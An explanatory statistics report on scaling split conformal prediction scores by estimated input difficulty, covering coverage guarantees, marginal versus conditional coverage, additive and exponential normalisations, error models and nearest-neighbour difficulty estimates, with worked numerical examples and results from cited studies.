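# Scaling conformal prediction scores by estimated input difficulty

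## What does a conformal interval guarantee?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's prediction into a range or set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate. For a model that forecasts a number (a regression model), the result is an interval, such as "between 34.6 and 49.4 minutes" instead of "42 minutes". For a model that picks a label (a classifier), it is a set of labels. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s onwards. Much of its appeal in machine learning is that it works with any model, including a linear regression, a neural network or a model that predicts very badly.

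The user chooses an allowed error rate α, which sets the target coverage at 1 − α. For example, α = 0.1 means that 90% of intervals should contain the true value.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace it to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. For regression it has four steps:

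1. Divide the labelled examples into two parts. Train the model f on one part and keep the other, the calibration set, out of training.
2. For each of the n calibration examples, compute a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly an answer fits the model's prediction. The basic choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". This score is the threshold, q.
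4. For a new input x, return the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Suppose a model predicts journey times, and 19 calibration journeys produce these absolute errors in minutes, already sorted:

0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.4, 2.7, 3.1, 3.3, 3.8, 4.2, 4.9, 5.5, 6.3, 7.4, 11.0

At 90% target coverage, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 7.4. If the model predicts 42 minutes for a new journey, the interval runs from 34.6 to 49.4. If it predicts 15, the interval runs from 7.6 to 22.4. The largest error, 11.0, could have been 200 without changing either interval.

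The calibration examples must be ones the model wasn't trained on. A model usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so its training errors are too small to show how far off it will be on new examples. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) warn in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* that intervals based on training errors can fall far short of their target coverage.

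The "+1" in the rank matters when there are few calibration examples. With ten examples and a 90% target, leaving it out would make the threshold the ninth smallest score, and the interval would contain the truth only 9/11 of the time, or 82%. Including it gives rank 10 and coverage of 10/11, or 91%. With eight examples, the rank is 9, which is more than the number of scores. The convention is then to set q to infinity and return every possible answer, which guarantees coverage but is useless. A finite interval needs at least nine calibration examples at 90% target coverage, and at least 99 at 99%.

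Splitting leaves fewer examples for training the model, because some are set aside for calibration. An older version, full conformal prediction, uses every example for both training and calibration, but it has to retrain the model for each candidate answer at each new input. Lei and colleagues compared the two in simulations. With 100 examples, ten input features and a linear trend, the average interval was 3.84 units wide with splitting and 3.53 with the full method. With 500 examples and 490 features, the widths were nearly equal (3.38 and 3.35), and the full method took about a thousand times as long. Most practitioners split because they accept somewhat wider intervals in exchange for much less computation.

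### The rank argument

To prove that this works, we consider the new journey together with the 19 calibration journeys. We don't know its true duration yet, but the model's prediction for it will have some error, so there are 20 errors in all. If nothing sets the new journey apart from the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so each rank has probability 1/20.

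The interval contains the truth exactly when the new error is at most q, the 18th smallest of the calibration errors. When there are no ties, a new error among the 18 smallest of all 20 has at most 17 calibration errors below it, so q lies above it and the interval contains the truth. A new error ranked 19th or 20th has at least 18 calibration errors below it, including q, so the interval misses the truth. The interval therefore contains the truth for 18 of the 20 equally likely ranks, a probability of 90%.

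The same count works for any n and α. Writing C(x) for the interval at input x, and assuming that the rank k does not exceed n:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1)

Rounding up adds less than one to the numerator, which gives a bound on each side:

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

On average, a 90% interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time, and at most about 90.1% of the time with 1,000 calibration examples. The lower bound goes back to Vovk, and Lei and colleagues added the upper bound.

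Ties affect only the upper bound. A new error equal to q counts as inside the interval, so ties can raise coverage but never lower it. If every score were identical, the interval would always contain the truth, whatever the target coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues account for this by adding to the upper bound the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) restates the proof and gives coverage as exactly k/(n+1), which is correct if there are no ties but should otherwise be "at least k/(n+1)". The distinction rarely matters for errors on a continuous scale, and breaking ties at random removes it.

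The argument assumes that nothing sets the new example apart from the calibration examples. It makes no assumptions about the model or the shape of the error distribution. The required property is called exchangeability, which means that the calibration and test examples could be reordered without changing their joint probability. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) define it as all N! orderings being equally likely for any collection of N values.

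Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but the proof doesn't require independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, even though they are not independent: an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Journeys from January and July are probably not exchangeable if the roads ice over, so a threshold calculated from one month's journeys has no guarantee in the other.

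### What the 90% refers to

The probability in the proof is taken over all the randomness in the procedure, including which examples land in the calibration set. Once that set is fixed, coverage over future inputs is a fixed number, and it will rarely be exactly 90%. For independent draws without ties, this coverage has a known distribution across calibration sets. When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, it is a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1−α)/(n+2).

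For the 19 journeys, that means coverage has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in twelve would give true coverage below 80%. The guarantee holds for 19 examples, but relying on a single set of 19 is risky. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%.

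The 90% guarantee also does not apply to any single interval. Shafer and Vovk explain this with a bet. Before seeing any data, a person can safely offer 19 to 1 odds that a 95% conformal prediction will be right, but may want to withdraw the offer after seeing the data and the resulting prediction. In classification, a method that is right 95% of the time can still sometimes return an empty set of labels, which is certainly wrong, or the set of all labels, which is certainly right.

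Coverage alone is also easy to achieve. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a method that ignores the data and still achieves exactly 90% coverage, by returning every possible answer with probability 90% and nothing otherwise.

Conformal predictions are therefore also judged by their efficiency, which is how small the intervals or label sets are on average at a given target coverage. In regression, the natural measure is interval length. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020) put coverage first in *Conformal Prediction*, because without that requirement the empty set would be the most efficient prediction.

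A worse model makes conformal intervals wider but does not weaken their coverage guarantee. In simulations by Lei and colleagues with 500 examples and 490 features, split conformal intervals covered 90.7% of new cases, with an average width of 3.4, in a setting where the model predicted well. In a setting where it predicted very badly, they covered 90.2%, with an average width of 15.0.

### One width for easy and hard inputs

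The guarantee also averages over inputs. Statisticians call this marginal coverage: how often the interval contains the truth across all inputs together. Conditional coverage is how often it does so within a given group of inputs, or at a given input x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

This is a much stronger requirement, and the rank argument does not establish it. Marginal coverage is the average of the coverage in each group, weighted by the group's share of the population, so it can be high even when coverage in one group is low. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme case in which group A is 90% of people and group B is 10%. The prediction always contains the truth for A and never for B, so marginal coverage meets the 90% target but the guarantee is of no use to people in group B.

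Split conformal prediction with absolute errors tends to produce this kind of result whenever some inputs are harder than others, because of the form of its score. The interval contains every answer y for which |y − f(x)| ≤ q, which is the range from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. The input x therefore changes the interval's centre but not its width, which is always 2q. In the journey example, the width is 14.8 minutes, whether the trip is a walk to the corner or a drive across a city at rush hour.

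A constant interval width does no harm where errors have the same spread everywhere. Lei and colleagues proved this for the long run, assuming that the noise has the same symmetric distribution at every input and that larger deviations are never more likely than smaller ones. If the model's predictions also converge to the true average, then, under a mild condition on the noise density, the split interval converges to the shortest interval with conditional coverage.

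The noise in real data often varies between inputs, which statisticians call heteroskedasticity. The model may also be less accurate in some regions than in others, which also makes the size of the errors vary. The threshold q then comes from a mixture of small and large errors, so it is too large for the easy inputs and too small for the hard ones.

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, show this with two artificial groups. Both follow the same upward trend, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the quiet group and 0.5 in the noisy one. They applied standard split conformal prediction with absolute errors at 80% target coverage:

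| | Noise (standard deviation) | Share of points inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet group | 0.1 | 100% |
| Noisy group | 0.5 | 60% |
| Both together | | 80% |

The overall coverage is exactly 80%, as intended, but neither group has 80% coverage. Someone who trusted that figure for a noisy case would be wrong 40% of the time instead of the expected 20%. Dewolf and colleagues remark that the hard regions usually matter most in practice, while the easy ones often supply most of the data.

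The same thing happens when difficulty changes gradually. Lei and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples in which the noise grew in proportion to x. They fitted a smooth curve to half of them and used the other half to calibrate a 90% band. The band contained 89.7% of 5,000 new points, but it covered too many at small x and too few at large x.

In the two-group case, setting a separate interval width for each group is fairer to the noisy group and also shortens the intervals on average. Suppose the noise is normal, the groups are equally large and the model has the trend right in both. A single threshold that covers 80% overall is then about 0.42, so every interval is about 0.84 wide. Covering 80% of each group separately takes a width of about 0.26 in the quiet group and 1.28 in the noisy one, an average of 0.77, which is about 8% shorter. The two widths are in the ratio of one to five, the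 same as the noise levels. The normalised score applies this idea by dividing each error by an estimate of how hard its input is before finding the threshold.

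## What does dividing by a difficulty estimate do?

The normalised score is the absolute error divided by a difficulty estimate:

s(x, y) = |y − ŷ(x)| / σ̂(x)

Here ŷ(x) is the model's prediction for the input x (f(x) in the previous section). The difficulty estimate σ̂(x) is a positive number that should be larger where the model's errors are larger. It depends only on the input, so we can compute it for a new case before we know its true value. It may come from a second model, an ensemble, or Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times, switching off random units each time.

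Dividing by a difficulty estimate changes which errors count as large. Suppose a model is off by 4 on two inputs. If their difficulty estimates are 1 and 4, their scores are 4 and 1. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman, 2014; first published 2011) gives the intuition that, of two equal errors, the one on the input where we expected the model to do well is stranger.

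### From the score to the interval

Everything else in split conformal prediction stays the same, including the rank that sets the threshold q. The interval for a new input x contains every answer y that scores at or below q:

|y − ŷ(x)| / σ̂(x) ≤ q

Because σ̂(x) is positive, we can multiply both sides by it without reversing the inequality:

|y − ŷ(x)| ≤ q · σ̂(x)

The interval therefore runs from ŷ(x) − q·σ̂(x) to ŷ(x) + q·σ̂(x), and its width is 2q·σ̂(x). The threshold q is still one number for all inputs, but it is a multiple of the difficulty estimate instead of an amount in minutes or dollars. An input with twice the difficulty estimate gets an interval twice as wide. If σ̂(x) is the same everywhere, the result is the ordinary constant-width interval.

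Dividing by a difficulty estimate does not move the interval's centre, so the interval extends equally far on both sides of the prediction. This works poorly when errors are lopsided, as with building projects, which often run far over budget but seldom far under. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe another score for such cases, called conformalized quantile regression. It starts with the interval between estimates of a low and a high quantile, then moves both ends outwards or inwards by the same amount.

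### Only the ratios matter

Multiplying σ̂ by a constant has no effect on the intervals. If every difficulty estimate becomes ten times larger, every score becomes ten times smaller. The order of the scores stays the same, so the same calibration example has the chosen rank. This makes q a tenth of what it was, which leaves the product q·σ̂(x) unchanged.

A difficulty estimate only has to get the ratios between inputs right, so one that is ten times too small on every input is as good as a correct one. The estimate doesn't have to be a standard deviation, or even be in the same units as the thing predicted.

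Zeni and colleagues cite a more general rule from Shafer and Vovk: any transformation that keeps the scores in order, such as squaring them all, leaves the prediction regions unchanged. But squaring only the denominator changes the intervals, because it changes the ratio between difficulty estimates. Estimates of 1 and 4, for example, become 1 and 16. The intervals therefore depend on whether σ̂ is a standard deviation or a variance, although the two contain the same information.

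### A bad estimate keeps the overall guarantee

The rank argument in the previous section works for any score computed by one rule that treats the calibration examples and the new example alike. The normalised score meets this condition if we fix ŷ and σ̂ before calibration, using separate data. Exchangeable examples then have exchangeable scores, so marginal coverage is at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the theorem for any score function built on separate training data.

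The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the accuracy of σ̂. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude in their nearest-neighbour paper that even with a totally wrong score the regions "will be useless, but they will never be misleading". For example, if we set σ̂ to one plus the last digit of a house number, 90% intervals would still contain the truth at least 90% of the time on average, but their widths would vary for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

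Overall coverage can hold even when the difficulty estimate is bad, but a bad estimate can leave one group of inputs with far less coverage than the target, which would mislead people in that group.

### One example, three denominators

Suppose half of all inputs are quiet, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and half are noisy, with a standard deviation of 4. The model predicts the average correctly in both groups, the calibration set is large enough that its sampling error is negligible, and target coverage is 90%. The table shows the results of leaving the errors undivided, dividing them by the true standard deviation σ, and dividing them by the other group's standard deviation (4 for quiet inputs and 1 for noisy ones).

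| Divide the error by | Quiet width | Noisy width | Mean width | Quiet coverage | Noisy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain scores) | 10.25 | 10.25 | 10.25 | 100% | 80% |
| σ | 3.29 | 13.16 | 8.22 | 90% | 90% |
| σ, swapped | 41.0 | 10.25 | 25.6 | 100% | 80% |

With plain scores, the threshold is 5.13. Errors on quiet inputs are almost never that large, so their intervals almost always contain the true value, and the noisy group needs only 80% coverage to bring the average to 90%. For a normal distribution, 80% of errors lie within 1.28 standard deviations, and the noisy group's standard deviation is 4, which gives a threshold of about 5.13.

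Dividing by the true σ gives the scores in both groups the same distribution. An error of 1 in the quiet group and an error of 4 in the noisy group both score 1. A threshold of 1.645 then covers 90% of each group, so the noisy group now meets the coverage target. The quiet intervals shrink to about a third of their former width and the noisy ones grow by 28%. On average, the intervals are 20% narrower.

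Swapping the two values divides quiet errors by 4 and noisy errors by 1. The noisy scores are then the raw errors, and the quiet scores are too small to ever reach the threshold, which is again 5.13. Noisy inputs get the same intervals as with plain scores. Quiet inputs get intervals four times as wide, although the plain intervals already covered them fully. The mean width is two and a half times that of plain scores, and overall coverage is still exactly 90%.

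The mistake therefore shows up in the widths and in each group's coverage, but never in the overall coverage. In this example, neither group's coverage can fall below 80%, because the groups are equally large and the other group's coverage can't exceed 100%. If a group made up only a tenth of the inputs, its coverage could fall to 0% while overall coverage stayed at 90%.

### Why the narrowest average covers the groups unequally

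Dividing by something other than the true σ can give a smaller average width. If we divide by σ + 1, the denominators are 2 and 5, and the threshold is about 1.09. The widths are 4.38 for quiet inputs and 10.94 for noisy ones, an average of 7.66, which is about 7% less than with the true σ. However, coverage is now 97% in the quiet group and 83% in the noisy one.

This happens because the same change in width affects coverage more in the quiet group. With intervals based on the true σ, both groups have 90% coverage. Widening the quiet intervals by 0.1 raises that group's coverage by about one percentage point. Narrowing the noisy intervals by 0.1 lowers that group's coverage by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because its errors are four times as spread out. Doing both leaves the average width unchanged and raises overall coverage above 90%, so we can then shorten the intervals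 until coverage returns to 90%.

This trade reduces the average width until a little extra width adds the same coverage in both groups, which happens when the probability density at the ends of the intervals is equal. In the example, the best widths are about 4.32 and 11.00, with coverage of 97% and 83%. Their average is 7.66 to two decimal places, so σ + 1 happens to be almost exactly the best choice. Plain scores go too far in the same direction. Almost none of the quiet group's errors are as large as 5.13, so widening its intervals that far adds almost no coverage.

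Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prove a general version of the equal-density rule from the two-group example. Among all methods whose coverage holds for every exchangeable distribution, the one with the smallest sets on average is a conformal predictor whose score is one divided by the conditional density of y given x. A threshold on that score admits every answer whose density is above a fixed level, which is the same for all inputs.

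This result is compatible with the nearest-neighbour paper, in which Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that dividing by an estimate of σ is asymptotically optimal. They assume plenty of data and normal noise whose mean and standard deviation vary smoothly with the input. The normalised interval then approaches the textbook prediction interval for a normal distribution, which they call "optimal in various senses". One of those senses is that it is the shortest interval with 90% coverage at each input. Tibshirani and colleagues require 90% coverage only on average over inputs, a weaker condition that allows shorter intervals.

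So a smaller mean width doesn't show that a difficulty estimate is better. Someone who cares only about the average, and for whom a miss is equally bad on any input, should prefer a mean width of 7.66 to one of 8.22, but someone who adopted scaling to protect the noisy group should prefer 8.22.

### The exponential and the added constant

In practice σ is unknown, and dividing by an estimate close to zero causes problems. A new input with a tiny σ̂ gets a tiny interval, however large the model's error turns out to be. A calibration example with a tiny σ̂ can get an enormous score. Each such score takes one of the few places above the threshold q, which pushes q up and widens the intervals for all inputs. At 99% target coverage with 99 calibration examples, the threshold is the largest score, so a single bad estimate can widen every interval. An estimate of zero or below makes the score meaningless.

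The earliest normalised score dealt with the last of these problems. It appeared in 2002 in the same paper that introduced split conformal prediction. Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, fitted ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to Boston house prices. They then used the same method to predict the logarithm of the absolute error, ln|y − ŷ(x)|. Calling that prediction μ(x), they set

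σ̂(x) = e^μ(x)

An exponential is positive even where the second model returns a negative number. It also undoes the logarithm, which puts the estimate back on the scale of the errors. At 90% target coverage, the scaling barely changed the median interval width on the house-price data.

The logarithm introduces a bias because averaging logarithms gives more weight to small errors and less to rare large ones. For normal noise, e^μ is about 0.53σ even if the second model is perfect. This doesn't matter in the two-group example, because the factor is the same in both groups and cancels. If some inputs had mostly small errors with an occasional huge one, the factor would not cancel, and their difficulty estimate would be too low compared with that of other inputs.

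In 2008 Papadopoulos, Gammerman and Vovk put the word "normalized" into the title of a conference paper, *Normalized nonconformity measures for regression conformal prediction* (2008). They applied the idea to full conformal prediction with nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the average label of the most similar training examples. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, credits this work with introducing the concept, although the 2002 paper already contains the score. The fuller nearest-neighbour paper of 2011 followed with six normalised scores. They measured difficulty by how far away the neighbours are, by how much their labels disagree, or by both. Each measure came in two forms, which in this report's notation are:

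|y − ŷ(x)| / (σ̂(x) + β) and |y − ŷ(x)| / e^(γσ̂(x))

The constant β keeps the denominator from falling below β, so no interval is narrower than 2qβ and no score becomes very large just because σ̂ is close to zero. The exponential form has a similar minimum, since its denominator is 1 when σ̂ is zero. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose it because it also grows quickly, which makes the score highly sensitive to inputs unusually far from the training examples. The parameter γ controls this sensitivity.

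The two forms distort the ratios between inputs in opposite ways. The next table uses the same two groups, with the true σ as the difficulty estimate.

| Divide the error by | Quiet width | Noisy width | Mean width | Quiet coverage | Noisy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ + 1 | 4.38 | 10.94 | 7.66 | 97% | 83% |
| σ + 10 | 8.06 | 10.25 | 9.16 | 100% | 80% |
| e^(σ/2) | 3.12 | 13.97 | 8.54 | 88% | 92% |
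| e^σ | 2.56 | 51.5 | 27.0 | 80% | 100% |

Adding a constant β to the difficulty estimate makes the interval widths more similar. As β grows, the denominators become nearly equal and the method approaches plain conformal prediction. Dewolf and colleagues warn that the constant introduces a strong bias if it is not carefully tuned, especially where the variance is small compared with the constant.

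Papadopoulos and Haralambous (2023) ran into this problem in *Reliable Prediction Intervals with Regression Neural Networks*, also first published in 2011. They divided a neural network's errors by e^μ + β and compared β = 0 with β = 0.5 on several datasets. In one dataset, from a simulation of bank queues, the task was to predict the share of customers turned away, and the labels spanned a range of only 0.48. At 90% target coverage, the median interval width was 0.059 with plain scores, 0.038 with β = 0 and 0.058 with β = 0.5, so adding the constant removed almost all of the gain.

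The same constant, β, helped on Boston house prices, which span a range of 45 (in thousands of dollars). Papadopoulos and Haralambous had only 99 calibration examples, so at 99% target coverage the threshold was the largest score. Leaving out the widest and narrowest tenths, the average interval width was 38.7 with plain scores, 39.9 with β = 0 and 34.9 with β = 0.5. Scaling without the constant was slightly worse than no scaling, as one would expect if a few very small difficulty estimates were inflating the threshold.

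The effect of a β of 0.5 thus depends heavily on the scale of σ̂. Once we add β, multiplying σ̂ by ten also matters, because β becomes smaller relative to σ̂. The nearest-neighbour paper addresses this by first dividing each difficulty measure by its median over the training examples. A typical input then has a difficulty of 1, and β = 0.5 means half the typical difficulty on any dataset.

The exponential form exaggerates differences in width because it turns differences in difficulty into ratios. The noisy group is four times as hard as the quiet one, but e^4 is about 20 times e^1. With e^σ, the noisy inputs get intervals more than 50 units wide, coverage of the quiet inputs drops to 80%, and the average width is even worse than with the swapped estimates. Choosing γ = 0.46 would restore the correct ratio of four, but a third group with a standard deviation of 8 would then get intervals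 about 25 times as wide as the quiet group's instead of 8 times. This problem arises when σ̂ is already on the scale of the errors. It doesn't affect the e^μ of 2002, where the exponential reverses a logarithm.

A third way to adjust the scaling is to raise σ̂ to a power. Papadopoulos did this with Gaussian process regression, a model that supplies a variance with each prediction. He divided the error by a root of that variance: the square root is the standard deviation, and higher roots make the scaling milder. On Boston house prices at 90% target coverage, using full conformal prediction, the mean widths were:

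| Divide the error by | Mean width |
|---|---|
| The variance | 9.68 |
| Its square root (the standard deviation) | 8.28 |
| Its cube root | 8.14 |
| Its fourth root | 8.15 |
| Its eighth root | 8.28 |
| Nothing | 8.47 |

Dividing by the variance was worse than not scaling at all. Dividing by the cube root of the variance gave the narrowest intervals, which fits the two-group example, where the best root is also close to the third. These intervals were only slightly narrower than those from dividing by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. They also missed 10.9% of the true values, compared with 10.5% for the square-root intervals. If the errors are roughly normal, that difference in miss rate alone would explain more than half of the gap in width.

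Bellotti (2020), in *Constructing normalized nonconformity measures based on maximizing predictive efficiency*, chose such parameters automatically by tuning the normalisation to make the intervals narrow, and found that the best values typically differ between target coverages. For the two groups, the narrowest average interval comes from β ≈ 0.94 at 90% target coverage and β ≈ 0.31 at 99%. The best β is smaller at 99% because those intervals reach further into the tails, where the normal density falls so steeply that shifting a little width between the groups is enough to equalise the density at the interval ends. Anyone tuning β this way needs to use data outside the calibration set and should check the coverage of the hard inputs afterwards, since the saved width tends to come from their intervals.

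## How can a second model or nearby examples estimate difficulty?

Each labelled example provides only one error, which is weak evidence of how hard the input is, because even a bad model is sometimes right by luck. A difficulty estimate therefore has to combine information from many examples. The most direct way is to train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors.

### Fitting an error model

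The error model is an ordinary regression model with an unusual label:

1. Train the first model, ŷ.
2. Compute its absolute errors, |y − ŷ(x)|, on labelled examples outside the calibration set.
3. Train a second model, g, to predict these errors from the inputs.
4. Set σ̂(x) = g(x), then calibrate as usual.

If g is trained to minimise squared error and has plenty of data, it approaches the average absolute error at each input. For normal noise that average is about 0.80σ, and the factor of 0.80 cancels.

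Even a perfect error model predicts individual errors badly. In the earlier two-group example, with standard deviations of 1 and 4, knowing the true σ explains only about 32% of the variance in the absolute errors, and the rest is random. So an error model that explains only a third of the variance hasn't necessarily failed.

The e^μ(x) of the 2002 paper comes from fitting the logarithm of the error instead. Besides keeping σ̂ positive, the logarithm makes the fitting problem more even. If an error is σ(x) times a random number Z with the same distribution everywhere, then

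ln|error| = ln σ(x) + ln|Z|

Taking logarithms gives the random part of the errors the same spread at every input. With raw errors, the spread is larger on hard inputs, so a few of those can dominate the fit. But logarithms turn predictions that are nearly exact by chance into outliers. An error of 0.001 has a logarithm of −6.9, and an error of zero has no logarithm, so practitioners often add a small constant to the errors first.

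Any regression method can serve as g. Papadopoulos and Haralambous replaced the ridge regression with a small neural network. *Copula-based conformal prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2021) calls this approach popular.

The gains from the original version varied a lot between datasets. Papadopoulos and colleagues reduced the median interval width on the simulated bank queues from 0.29 to 0.24 at 90% target coverage and from 0.39 to 0.28 at 95%. The median width on a dataset of computer activity fell from 8.89 to 8.77 at 90% and from 11.81 to 10.71 at 95%.

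### Why training errors are the wrong errors

The first model's errors on its own training data are too small to use in step 2. An extreme case is a model that copies the label of the most similar training example. Every training example is most similar to itself, so every training error is zero and g can't learn which inputs are difficult.

Training errors usually shrink most where the model is least reliable. If they were all too small by the same factor, the factor would cancel. The uneven shrinkage can be calculated exactly for linear regression, where each training example has a leverage h, between 0 and 1, that measures how strongly its own label pulls the fitted line towards it. Inputs unlike the rest have high leverage. If the noise has standard deviation σ everywhere, the training error has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − h), while the error on a new example at the same input has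 a standard deviation of σ√(1 + h).

With σ = 1, a typical and an unusual input might compare like this:

| | Leverage | Training error | Error when left out of training | Error on a new example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical input | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Unusual input | 0.80 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

An error model fitted to the training errors would rate the unusual input as less than half as hard as the typical one, when it is actually 31% harder. Marginal coverage would still hold, because the calibration errors come from held-out data, but the unusual input would get a narrower interval than the typical one when it needs a wider one.

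The simplest fix is to hold out some examples when training the first model and fit g to its errors on them. The labelled examples must then be split three ways, which leaves fewer for training the first model or for calibration. Reusing the calibration set to fit g would avoid the third split but violate the requirement that σ̂ be fixed before calibration.

Cross-validation avoids the extra split. We divide the training examples into ten parts, for example, train the model on nine and record its errors on the tenth, and repeat until every example has an error from a model that wasn't trained on it. Then we fit g to all these errors and retrain ŷ on the whole training set. This takes ten extra rounds of training. The errors also come from models trained on slightly less data than the final one, which matters most for unusual inputs. In the table, leaving out the unusual example gives an error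 of 2.24 instead of 1.34, because little other data constrains the line there. The larger error exaggerates the difficulty, but it puts the two inputs in the right order.

Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, provide such errors with little extra computation. Each tree trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the examples. An example's out-of-bag error is the error of the average prediction from the trees that left it out. In a forest of 500 trees, about 184 leave out any given example.

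*Regression conformal prediction with random forests* (Johansson and colleagues, 2014) used out-of-bag errors instead of a separate calibration set. It compared forests with neural networks and nearest-neighbour models on 33 public datasets. The forests gave significantly narrower intervals at almost every target coverage, with both plain and normalised scores. Plain scores don't use difficulty estimates, so at least part of the forests' advantage came from something else. According to Papadopoulos, forest researchers have used both a separate error model and the average error of an input's nearest neighbours to normalise scores.

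### Distance to neighbours and spread of their labels

When the first model is itself a nearest-neighbour model, its neighbours offer a difficulty estimate without any error model. The nearest-neighbour paper of 2011 defined two quantities from the k training examples closest to x:

- d(x) is the sum of their distances from x.
- v(x) is the standard deviation of their labels.

Both values are relative to the median over the training examples, as before. They pick up different kinds of difficulty. Distance is large where training data are sparse, but it can't detect noise in a crowded region. Label spread does detect noise. It can also be large where the labels rise steeply, even if their average is a good prediction, and small where a few distant neighbours happen to agree. Adding the two covers more cases:

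|y − ŷ(x)| / (β + d(x) + v(x))

An exponential version is also available, with e^(γd(x)) + e^(ρv(x)) in the denominator. Only distance worked with full conformal prediction. That method treats each candidate answer as a label, so the label spread of nearby examples would change with every candidate.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested these scores on six datasets with ten runs of cross-validation, setting β, γ and ρ to 0.5 throughout. The table gives the change in average interval width compared with plain scores, for split conformal prediction and the versions with an added β. The averages leave out the widest 10% and the narrowest 10% of intervals.

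| Dataset | k | Distance, 90% | Label spread, 90% | Both, 90% | Distance, 99% | Label spread, 99% | Both, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 4 | −12% | −11% | −17% | −20% | −1% | −25% |
| Bank queues | 4 | −12% | −21% | −24% | −23% | −3% | −25% |
| Robot arm, acceleration | 6 | −3% | −3% | −6% | −6% | +4% | −6% |
| Robot arm, position | 7 | −1% | +1% | −2% | −3% | +6% | −3% |
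| Computer activity | 8 | −7% | −12% | −12% | −12% | −11% | −16% |
| Age of abalone | 16 | −5% | −10% | −9% | −12% | −10% | −13% |

For Boston, using both quantities reduced the average interval width from $13,700 to $11,300 at 90% target coverage, and from $41,600 to $31,100 at 99%. Across the six datasets and three target coverages, one of the two combined scores gave the narrowest intervals on average in 17 of 18 cases. With every method, the share of true values that the intervals failed to contain was close to the intended share.

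Label spread did much worse at 99% target coverage than at 90% on the datasets with few neighbours. On abalone, with 16 neighbours, its gain was the same at both levels. A likely reason is that a standard deviation computed from four labels is very noisy. Sometimes four neighbours agree by chance, and the resulting tiny σ̂ inflates the threshold, especially at high coverage.

We can calculate the cost of this noise in a simple case. Suppose the labels are normal with the same mean and standard deviation everywhere, so there are no differences in difficulty to find. The model predicts the plain average of the k neighbours, and we divide by their label spread without adding β. The score then follows a multiple of Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. With a large calibration set, the average interval compares with the plain one as follows:

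| Neighbours | Extra width at 90% | Extra width at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 109% |
| 16 | 5% | 13% |

A difficulty estimate helps only if it captures enough real variation in difficulty to outweigh its own noise. Adding β to the estimate reduces the harm from noise. Using more neighbours does too, but the estimate then describes a wider region around x. Distance to the neighbours avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the labels.

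The same weakness may explain a result from drug research. In *Conformal prediction of small-molecule drug resistance in cancer cell lines*, Hernández-Hernández, Vishwakarma and Ballester (2022) used data on about 50,000 molecules to predict how strongly molecules inhibit the growth of 60 kinds of cancer cell. Their first model was either a random forest or XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. They paired each with three error models: a forest, XGBoost and nearest neighbours, the default in their software. With three ways of dividing the training data, this made 1,080 conformal models.

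All six pairings had median coverage within about 0.2 percentage points of the target, at targets from 80% to 95%, but their interval widths differed substantially. With nearest neighbours as the error model, Hernández-Hernández and colleagues found that the median width grew rapidly with target coverage, until the intervals were too wide to be informative. A noisy σ̂ would likely have this effect, although they did not test this explanation. Changing the split between training and calibration data made no visible difference in the one pairing they checked, which used a forest for both models.

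### Models that supply their own variance

Some models produce a variance with each prediction, which can serve as σ̂² without further training. In Gaussian process regression, a covariance function k(x, x′) says how closely the values at two inputs should be related, usually less so the further apart they are. The predictive variance at x is

σ̂²(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹k_x + σ_n²

Here k(x, x) is the uncertainty before any data, and σ_n² is the noise variance. K contains the covariances between training inputs, and k_x contains those between x and each training input. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that the training examples remove. For example, if k(x, x) = 1 and σ_n = 0.1, σ̂ is about 1.0 far from all the data but at most about 0.14 right next to a training example.

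The labels don't appear in this formula and affect σ̂ only through the fitted settings, such as the noise level, which is the same for every input. A standard Gaussian process therefore measures something close to distance from the training data. It doesn't distinguish a low-noise region from a high-noise one if both have equally many examples.

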